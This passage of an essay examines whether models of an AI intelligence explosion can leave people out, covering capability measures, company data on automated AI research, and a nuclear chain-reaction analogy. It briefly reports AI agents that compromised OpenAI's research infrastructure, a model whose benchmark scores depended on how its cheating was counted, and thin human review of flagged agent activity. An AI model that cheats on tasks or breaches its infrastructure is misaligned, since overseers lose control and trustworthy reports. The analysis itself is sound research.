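There is some evidence that the weight of human labour in the equation shifts. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) compares research that uses deep learning with ordinary research in the United States, and finds that the deep-learning research depends notably more on capital, such as computers. The paper estimates that wide use of such methods could raise American productivity growth to two or three times its recent 0.8 per cent a year. If the finding about capital is right, a new research tool changes the weight of labour, and past estimates of that weight become unreliable as the tool spreads.

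The duplication exponent λ has a similar problem, because economists estimate it from human researchers, who differ in training and interests. A thousand copies of one AI system might all have the same idea and waste most of their effort. They might also coordinate better than any human laboratory. Using the human estimate of λ in a model where AI systems have replaced the researchers means assuming that these effects cancel out.

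The economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this objection in 1976. He argued that relationships estimated under one government policy can't be trusted to predict the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

The human numbers in these models have to be measured rather than derived, like the constants of physics, but they can change when a parliament passes a law, unlike the charge of an electron. Modellers could add an equation for how these numbers change, but this work has barely begun. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists research taste, meaning the judgement of which problems are worth pursuing, among the things still to model. It also lists the decision to automate AI research, which current models assume instead of explaining. An equation for that decision would need to specify how companies weigh speed against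 risk, and this would again have to come from observation.

Some models leave people out by assumption. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from Forethought, assumes that once AI has automated the research, the amount of research labour is proportional to the level of AI software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill say that their probabilities don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, and that the overall chance of acceleration is therefore lower, but they don't say by how much.

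The critics' answer is a strong objection to using these equations to predict a date, but a weaker argument that the claim is meaningless. In the model, growth can't exceed k/h whatever h turns out to be, and this limit shows which fact about people would make the difference.

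## Whether the thing that explodes can be measured without people

The bottleneck formula limits how fast A can grow, but a growth rate is meaningful only if A has a scale. If that scale refers to people, even a closed model includes them. The closed position therefore needs a measure of capability that doesn't refer to people.

Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that researchers don't agree on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, and that even if they did, they would still have to decide how far apart the systems are.

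### Ranking the systems

Suppose one AI system solves 90 per cent of a set of mathematics problems and 50 per cent of a set of writing tasks, while another solves 70 and 75 per cent. With equal weights, the second system leads 72.5 to 70. If mathematics counts double, the first leads 76.7 to 71.7. We can't work out from the scores which weights to use, and the ranking is the same under all weights only when one system does better on everything.

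For an intelligence explosion, one could weight each ability by how much it helps AI research. This is less arbitrary, but someone has to find out which abilities the research needs, and the answer may change as the research changes.

Some researchers would not rank systems by such scores. As Ord notes, Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. If a company raises a system's scores only by training it on far more data, the system becomes more capable but, on Chollet's view, no more intelligent.

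### How far apart they are

Chess programs are easier to rank because they can play each other. Their Elo ratings also put them on a scale where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning, ignoring draws. The table shows a program that starts with the same rating as a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
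| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The Elo lead grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially, by a third each year, and the percentage levels off, although all three describe the same games. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength measured by odds. Thorstad's observation that chess programs have improved only linearly therefore partly reflects the Elo scale. To put chess strength into a growth equation, a modeller would have to know which of these numbers speeds up the next improvement.

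The next table shows which statements about A survive a change of scale that keeps every system in the same order.

| Statement | Changes of scale that preserve it |
|---|---|
| One system is more capable than another | all |
| A passes a fixed marker on a certain date | all |
| A grows exponentially | only a few, such as multiplying by a constant |
| A has a finite-time singularity | all that have no upper limit |

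The last row extends the earlier point about logarithms to measures with an upper limit. In the r = 2 example, A starts at 1 and becomes infinite at year 10. If B = A/(1 + A), then B starts at 0.5, is about 0.91 at year 9 and reaches 1 at year 10, when it is rising at only 0.1 a year. A plot of B would show a steady climb to its maximum.

Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates. But the singularity at the centre remained in any coordinates. Ord applies this distinction to an AI system's mean time between failures. If that time becomes infinite, it only means that the system gets 100 percent of the tasks right. That would be impressive but not paradoxical, and other systems might still be far more capable at harder tasks.

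So an infinite A may mean only that a system has exhausted the test. This weakens the main attraction of the strong definition, that a quantity which passes every number must also pass the human level. That follows only if the human level is on the same scale, and a test of one skill doesn't measure the human level in other skills.

Claims about when AI will pass a marker, meaning a fixed level of ability, are more robust because they hold on every scale that ranks systems in the same order. The usual marker is human-level ability, but the best AI system of 2026 would also work and doesn't refer to human abilities. A closed model can therefore predict when AI systems will overtake a series of older ones. But whether this progress is accelerating depends on how far apart the markers are, and that distance depends on the scale.

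### Every computable task at once

Hutter hoped to use the measure he had developed with Shane Legg to determine whether intelligence had exploded in his virtual society. Legg and Hutter presented the measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then made each part exact.

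An environment is a process that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one example, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices and changes its guess.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

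V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and the definition includes only environments where this total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so agents score higher if they do well when the simplest explanation is the right one.

The formula does not refer to humans, and Legg and Hutter call the measure "in no way anthropocentric". IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can do only one thing, and a simple program that records which actions have led to reward in the past scores higher. Legg and Hutter were not sure that people would score especially well, since much of the human brain specialises in processing input from the human senses. A machine might therefore exceed the human score while still being unable to do much of what people do.

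Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition can be exact even if tests only approximate it, just as randomness has an exact definition although no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence has no pattern. This is a good reply if the question is whether the claim has a meaning. Two other features of the measure are more serious problems.

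Universal intelligence, Υ, can't exceed 1, because no total reward exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. It therefore can't have a finite-time singularity. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, but computable agents can get arbitrarily close to its score. A modeller could let A be 1 divided by the distance to AIXI's score, so that A goes to infinity as the distance goes to zero. A singularity would then mean that machines approach AIXI's score by a certain date. That claim is definite and doesn't refer to people, but it is a strange substitute for the claim of an intelligence explosion.

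The measure is strange because it gives far more weight to simple environments than to complex ones. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 1 in 10³⁰¹, and a realistic AI laboratory would surely take far more bits. A machine could therefore become a thousand times better at AI research, and nothing else, without visibly changing its score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the broader complaint that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

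The other feature is the reference machine, in effect the programming language in which program length is measured for K. Changing the language changes K by at most the length of a translator, which is a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter admitted that a different reference machine could still change how agents compare. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

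Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. Their construction works like this:

1. Take AIXI, built for some reference machine, and find its first action.
2. Design an environment that pays nothing for ever after that action, and the full reward for ever after any other.
3. Choose a new reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it gets 99.9 per cent of the weight.

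On the new machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently from AIXI scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter use a similar trick to find a machine on which doing nothing earns almost the highest possible score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

The new machine is contrived, but it is hard to say what disqualifies it. It can run every program for the old machine with only about ten extra bits, since ten bits reduce a weight about a thousandfold. Leike and Hutter note that requiring translators to be short in both directions only moves the choice to the starting machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but the stable distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

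The choice of reference machine may matter less in practice. Legg and Joel Veness turned the measure into a working test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), using one simple reference machine. The test ranked their agents sensibly, and minor changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. But a ranking is sensible if it agrees with what researchers already believe about the agents, so human judgement still decides which machines are acceptable.

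A new reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, so the choice of machine is part of the claim. A defender could reply that people also chose the metre, and that this doesn't make length depend on people. But changing from metres to feet never changes which of two rods is longer.

### Capability from benchmark losses

Jafari and colleagues start from tests that AI companies already run. On each benchmark they record a loss L, which is lower for better systems, and compare it with the loss L_ref on a chosen reference date. After their normalisation, capability is:

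I = Σ w ln(L_ref/L), summed over the benchmarks

The weights w add up to 1. With a single benchmark, a system that halves the loss gains ln 2, or about 0.69.

The irreducible loss on each benchmark cancels out of this formula, but it sets the maximum noted earlier. If the loss was 4 on the reference date and no system can get below 1, the maximum of I is ln 4, or about 1.39.

That leaves only infinite speed at a finite level. Their equations keep the speed finite as long as capability and resources are finite, so compute, data, energy or capital would have to become infinite by the same date. Whether the speed becomes infinite also depends on the scale used to measure the level. For example, if the distance to the maximum shrinks as the square root of the time left, the speed becomes infinite at the end, but the square of that distance shrinks at a constant rate.

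The upper limit may not hold, because Jafari and colleagues allow the minimum loss to be merely an "accepted" value, which a system might beat. The quantity I could then grow without limit, but only if the loss on some benchmark fell towards zero. In that case the system would have stopped making mistakes on a fixed set of questions, as in Ord's example of mean time between failures.

The framework's test for a runaway, a growth exponent above 1, has the separate problem noted earlier, that the exponent depends on where the scale has its zero. Jafari and colleagues correctly say that adding a constant to I doesn't affect whether it becomes infinite. They then conclude that the exponent doesn't depend on the benchmark weights or on any order-preserving change to the individual losses. This doesn't follow, since even adding a constant changes the exponent. If dI/dt = I² and J = I + b, then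 dJ/dt = (J − b)², and the exponent for J is:

2J/(J − b)

This equals 2 at every level only if b is zero. Such a shift can hide a real runaway as well as suggest a false one. Suppose the r = 2 example starts on the reference date. The framework sets capability to zero on that date, so J = I − 1.

| Year | I | J | Exponent for I | Exponent for J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.4 |
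| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1.8 |

For the first five of the ten years before the singularity, the measured exponent is below 1, which counts as evidence of safety. Choosing a later reference date would restart this period. The exponent for J approaches 2 as J increases, so the shift would stop mattering once J was high enough, but J may never get that high on a scale that ends at 1.39.

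### Measures in use

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The unit is therefore human working time.

METR's unit depends on people, because the time a task takes people is not an estimate of some other quantity that instruments could measure directly. Horsepower, by contrast, began as a comparison with horses, but engineers can measure an engine's power without a horse. A task that no person can do has no length in METR's unit, so the scale stops working at about the level of Good's ultraintelligent machine, much as Eden argued that IQ does. Measurement gets expensive long before that, since timing a 270-hour task means paying a skilled person for nearly seven working weeks.

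In June 2026 METR reported a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. Deciding whether a model cheated requires a judgement about what the person who set the task wanted. Some of the uncertainty also comes from METR's tasks, which it had said in May could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

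According to Ord, an AI system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's test, but it would not necessarily be as intelligent as a person, because it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. He also doubts that growth in the horizon would make generation times shrink rapidly, since the horizon measures duration, not speed.

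The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures AI systems without using human working time. Epoch fits a statistical model to the results of many benchmarks, giving each system an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. The gap between the two predicts the system's score on that benchmark. The highest ability rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch puts recent growth at about 14 points a year.

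Each additional point on the index multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, as with Elo ratings. A steady gain of 14 points a year is therefore linear growth in ability but exponential growth in the odds, so the index doesn't settle which scale to use. The index can also run out of questions that are hard enough. In the simplest models of this type, a system that answers every question correctly has no finite best estimate of its ability.

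People write the benchmarks, but human performance isn't always the standard. A proof is valid or not regardless of who set the problem, but the standard for a benchmark of essays is what human readers think of them.

### Efficiency needs no human yardstick

Supporters of a closed model can reply that they don't need to measure intelligence, because A can be computing efficiency, the amount of work an AI system does with a given amount of computing. If a system that needed a thousand chips last year does the same work on five hundred today, its efficiency has doubled. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of copies that can run on the same chips, which gives A a natural scale and "exponential" a definite meaning.

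A measure of capability still has to specify the work being done. In the 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, as Ord describes it, AI systems do research as well as a human, and A is their efficiency at doing it. The human level is no longer part of the scale, but it still defines the work. A modeller can remove it by choosing a particular AI system as the standard and counting how many copies of it the chips could run. That definition doesn't refer to people, and I think it is the best capability measure available to the closed side.

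Ord calls a runaway on this scale a labour explosion, and he grants that an actual intelligence explosion still has to be modelled. But he considers the labour model something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would when that was the better investment.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of the definition of intelligence. They imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person does. We would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. By the same reasoning, an AI system that needs half as many chips as before is more efficient but no more intelligent.

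More labour also may not bring every ability. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Ord warns that without such a check, performance might level off even with unlimited computing. Machines could then complete a singularity in efficiency and still be worse than people at some tasks. That would matter for Good's claim, because his machine has to surpass people in all their intellectual activities. It might not matter much for a claim about the speed of AI research, if programs can check most of that research's results.

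The choice of measure matters least for generation times. Ord's Zeno condition, that these times add up to a finite total, depends only on time. Someone has to decide what counts as one turn of the loop, but a company can record when each training run starts and ends without knowing how intelligent the resulting system is. Ord's other condition is that A has no ceiling. If it holds on one scale without an upper limit, it holds on all such scales.

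## Whether people can be left out of the research loop

A closed model approximates AI research fairly well only if the steps people still do no longer limit its speed. The bottleneck formula shows that people's share of the work is a poor guide to whether those steps limit it. The best evidence would be a record of where AI research projects are held up, and by whom. AI companies have published fragments of such a record, and most outside studies measure ordinary programming instead.

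### What the AI companies report

Anthropic rates its own research on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Its AI model Claude "leads" when it completes the work with only high-level human supervision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude led under 1 per cent of this work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. AI agents did at least large parts of the task in more than 90 per cent of the work, often under close human direction.

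One reason for caution is that Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Another is that the share of projects that Claude leads can rise without any human step disappearing. If researchers keep leading 100 projects a month while Claude goes from leading one to leading 35, Claude's share rises from 1 to 26 per cent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long agents run. In mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and by November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends a day on a dead end still adds a day to the total.

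Another of OpenAI's figures is more informative about people's role. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks from researchers, and how long each task would have taken a person. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI adds that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

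The closest measure of delay is a figure from Anthropic, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. In a single such session, an infinitely fast Claude would save only a fifth of the time, whereas a person who always answered at once would make the session five times as fast. But a researcher who runs five sessions side by side can keep one of them busy at any moment, so instant answers might not make the research as a whole five times as fast. The figure still suggests that human attention is scarcer than machine time.

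People have already given up most of the checking of agent activity. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 records of it a week as possibly harmful, and people read about fifty of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that this is at most about one in a million of all records. People do so little of this monitoring that it hardly slows the research, but their review of new code does. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produced so much code that reviewing it had become the constraint at Anthropic by June.

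### What happens when machines write the code

In 2025 METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers and found that AI tools made them 19 per cent slower. A year later it surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The tools had improved greatly in between, but a survey is weaker evidence than a trial. Early code-completion tools, for example, had little or no measurable effect even though developers liked them.

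*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it goes in. Developers had unlimited access to commercial AI tools.

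The average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adoption, and with colleagues in the same month, and their main estimate of AI's effect was 1.46 times as many. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave average effects of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows as people gain experience with the tools.

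The results for review bear more directly on human bottlenecks. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The formula for a fixed human share would predict a queue. Instead, the company let machines do much of the reviewing:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
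| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Developers didn't reverse a larger share of the changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. The company relieved a human bottleneck by accepting less human review, so whether a human step limits the pace depends partly on how much unchecked work an organisation will tolerate.

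*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a less dramatic picture from a larger sample, of between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, and later fell below 30 per cent. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those without signs of AI use.

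Neither study took place inside a leading AI company, and neither measured research. They show that human checking can shrink quickly in programming, where automated tests catch many mistakes. There is no comparable test for choosing a research question.

### An AI agent in charge of the whole project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this harder case, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credit, additional chips for experiments and full web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

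They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Yet the agents had completed all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to faulty computing environments and hundreds of experiments. This surprised the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

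The agents failed at judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked AI reviewers for criticism, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. In response, they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

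Two projects are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all the same failures in a second run on one of the questions. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. They concede that nobody knows how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research of this kind. If most progress comes from improving a measurable score, agents that lack judgement could still do most of the research.

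Other evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Anthropic compared AI and human choices in its own research. Models released in 2025 beat the human choice half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. But picking a good next step is easier than running a project, which also requires noticing when a series of steps has produced no progress.

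An automated system has also produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. When two NeurIPS committees assessed the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the one that is accepted.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

The research loop could become strong enough to accelerate without adding people, even while people still work in it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore asks whether AI progress would speed up if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stayed fixed. It calls such a speedup self-sustaining acceleration.

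The calculation measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On past data, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The paper also estimates that algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. If that holds, the loop sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points more than doubles research effort, which means each point must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

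To estimate the actual figure, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. If Claude had not made them any more productive in early 2025, the gain would be about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. The paper treats the fourfold gain as an overestimate. Technical workers reported to METR that they were 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

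The gap between 9 per cent and the 15 per cent threshold is uncertain. The threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the paper also cites an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain. With everything else unchanged, a tenfold gain would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would be enough. The threshold could also be higher than 15 per cent. The share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may have grown much faster than the paper assumes. The 9 per cent is itself an average over more than a year, and the latest points probably add more than the early ones did. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's co-authors, concludes that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

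In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reach the more urgent conclusion that productivity gains, though still below the threshold for an explosion, are probably approaching it. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern neural networks, as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They base this conclusion on the same calculation, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

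Chan and colleagues cite data from three subfields of AI research suggesting that doubling research effort yields between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of efficiency. They estimate that if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They list four possible obstacles: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, slow processes such as training runs, and tasks that are hard to automate. Only the last requires a variable for people, so a closed model could include the other three. Chan and colleagues say they lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress.

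It may also be hard to tell when the loop passes the threshold. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR thinks AI systems are probably contributing to a doubling of the rate at which Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why such a speed-up doesn't show whether the loop has passed the threshold. It derives a number, like the reproduction number of an epidemic, that exceeds 1 when each improvement leads to further improvements that more than replace it. This number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast while it stays below 1 if researchers become more productive for other reasons.

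### Still binding, or vanishing fast

Those who expect human steps to keep setting the pace can point to the idle sessions, the interventions in OpenAI's tasks and the two rejected papers, and to the fact that agents have done best on problems that a program can score. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) note in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that several prominent researchers think AI is picking only the low-hanging fruit. If so, the rising shares of work done by AI cover only the easy part of research, and people are still needed for the hard part.

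People who expect the human steps to disappear use the same evidence. Engineering looked like a human bottleneck until recently, but it was no longer one in Kirgis and colleagues' test. The software company replaced much of its human review within a year of setting its target. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand the remaining steps to AI. They report that leading companies expect AI agents to run the whole process in 2027 or 2028.

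For now, the evidence favours the first group. The speed of AI research in 2026 still depends on people, so a model that leaves them out would get it wrong. The second group's claim is about the next few years, and it depends on whether companies can train AI in research judgement as they trained it in programming. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study found most of the faults that the human experts found, but mixed the serious ones in with trivial ones. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts as a training signal. But the reviewers in the study saw only bad papers and rejected them, so they may reject everything. An inexpensive test would be to give them a mixture of good and bad unpublished papers.

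Anthropic has described a future in which neither group is entirely right. The Decoder reports that in this scenario, AI keeps making research more efficient while people keep control of its direction, so a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic sees itself on this path. People would do very little of the work, but a closed model would leave out their decisions about where the research goes.

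### People who decide to stop

So far, people have appeared in the loop because machines needed them. People can also choose to stay in the loop or to halt it. Even a research process that could be fully automated needs someone to allow it to run, and Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make such decisions.

OpenAI made several of them in 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that its training runs depended on. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it restricted work on its new model Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

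The August restrictions changed which models OpenAI worked on much more than how much work it did. In the following week, the computing power devoted to models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent, but the amount going to other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the decline. These figures imply that total computing in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2 per cent.

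No closed model could have predicted the dates or lengths of these interruptions. A single two-week pause only shifts the curve by two weeks, as a power cut would. But the actions of capable agents caused this pause, so pauses may become more frequent as capability rises.

Suppose capability follows the r = 2 curve, which becomes infinite at year 10, but the company stops for two weeks after every doubling. Infinitely many doublings would then take an infinite amount of time, so Ord's Zeno condition fails and there is no singularity. The first twenty doublings, which multiply capability by about a million, take only about nine months longer than they would without the pauses. After that, the pauses take up nearly all the time, so capability doubles about every two weeks.

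Whether a company would keep pausing depends on competition and the law. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic has asked for a global mechanism to slow or pause development, with a way to verify that others comply. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how much capabilities rise within a given period. Such a limit would cap the growth rate directly, however little of the research people still did.

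People outside the companies can also slow the loop. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

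## The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a sound precedent for a closed model of the explosion itself, but a much weaker one for a closed model of the danger. They are dangerous and work by a runaway process, which physicists can define without mentioning governments or soldiers. A supporter of closed models can therefore ask why an intelligence explosion should be any different.

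### The chain reaction

A uranium-235 nucleus that absorbs a neutron usually splits, a process called fission, and releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of the new neutrons escape, other nuclei absorb some without splitting, and the rest cause more fissions. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in 1938. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, nuclear physicists saw almost at once that a large enough mass of uranium-235 might sustain a runaway chain reaction.

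The multiplication factor M is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If M is 0.9, each generation is a tenth smaller than the one before, and a single fission leads to about ten in total before the chain dies out. If M is 1, the reaction continues at a constant rate, as in a steadily running power station, and if M is above 1, the reaction grows.

Suppose M is 2 and the chain starts with one fission. The first 77 generations add up to about 1.5 × 10²³ fissions, which release roughly as much energy as one kiloton of TNT. At about ten nanoseconds per generation, this takes less than a microsecond, and half the energy comes in the last ten nanoseconds.

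The generation time matters as much as M. In a power reactor, a small fraction of the neutrons emerge seconds late, which raises the average generation time to about a tenth of a second. If M is 1.001, the power doubles in just over a minute, so operators have time to respond. With ten-nanosecond generations, the same M would double the power in seven microseconds.

"Explosion" therefore has an exact meaning in this case, which is that M is above 1 and the generations are so short that the energy blows the material apart. More neutrons then escape, M falls below 1, and the reaction stops. Growth at a constant M is only exponential, which supports Ord's view that growth can be dangerous without being singular.

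Only the physical properties of the surroundings affect the calculation. Nearby material can reflect escaping neutrons, which raises M. At Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory, the physicist Otto Frisch once leaned over a stack of uranium, and the hydrogen in his body reflected enough neutrons to nearly set off a runaway reaction. The equations include that hydrogen but not his intentions. Chain reactions can even start without people. About two billion years ago, they ran in uranium deposits at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, where groundwater slowed the neutrons.

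This closed description works because fissions are easy to count and follow a law that doesn't change. Nobody has to decide how much one fission is worth compared with another, and a uranium nucleus in the seventy-seventh generation is the same as one in the first. AI systems change with every generation, so a value of r measured this year may be wrong for the next system.

Physicists can also tell when they are approaching the threshold. Below it, one fission leads to 1/(1 − M) fissions in total, which is 10 when M is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Someone who adds fuel a little at a time can track this total as it rises and stop before M reaches 1. The similar threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* is harder to anticipate, because people keep adding improvements of their own.

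### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Physicists once answered a claim about global catastrophe almost entirely by calculation. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing enough energy to ignite the air around them and eventually the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

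In 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report. It runs as follows:

1. In a patch of very hot air, some nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy.
2. The products collide with other particles and pass the energy on, some of it to electrons.
3. The electrons lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.
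4. The burning can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than radiation removes it.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It fell as the temperature rose, to only about 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts, or more than a hundred billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke estimate that bombs heat the atmosphere to a few million degrees.

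The calculation needed only an upper limit on the fusion rate. The three physicists assumed that nuclei with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion would fuse whenever they touched, and that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they thought realistic. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the rate and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed.

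Despite its central result, the 1946 report recommended further work, because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Later tests used much more powerful bombs, which reduced the estimated safety margin. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium (the heavy form of hydrogen) as the water contains, and a bomb with a yield of twenty million megatons.

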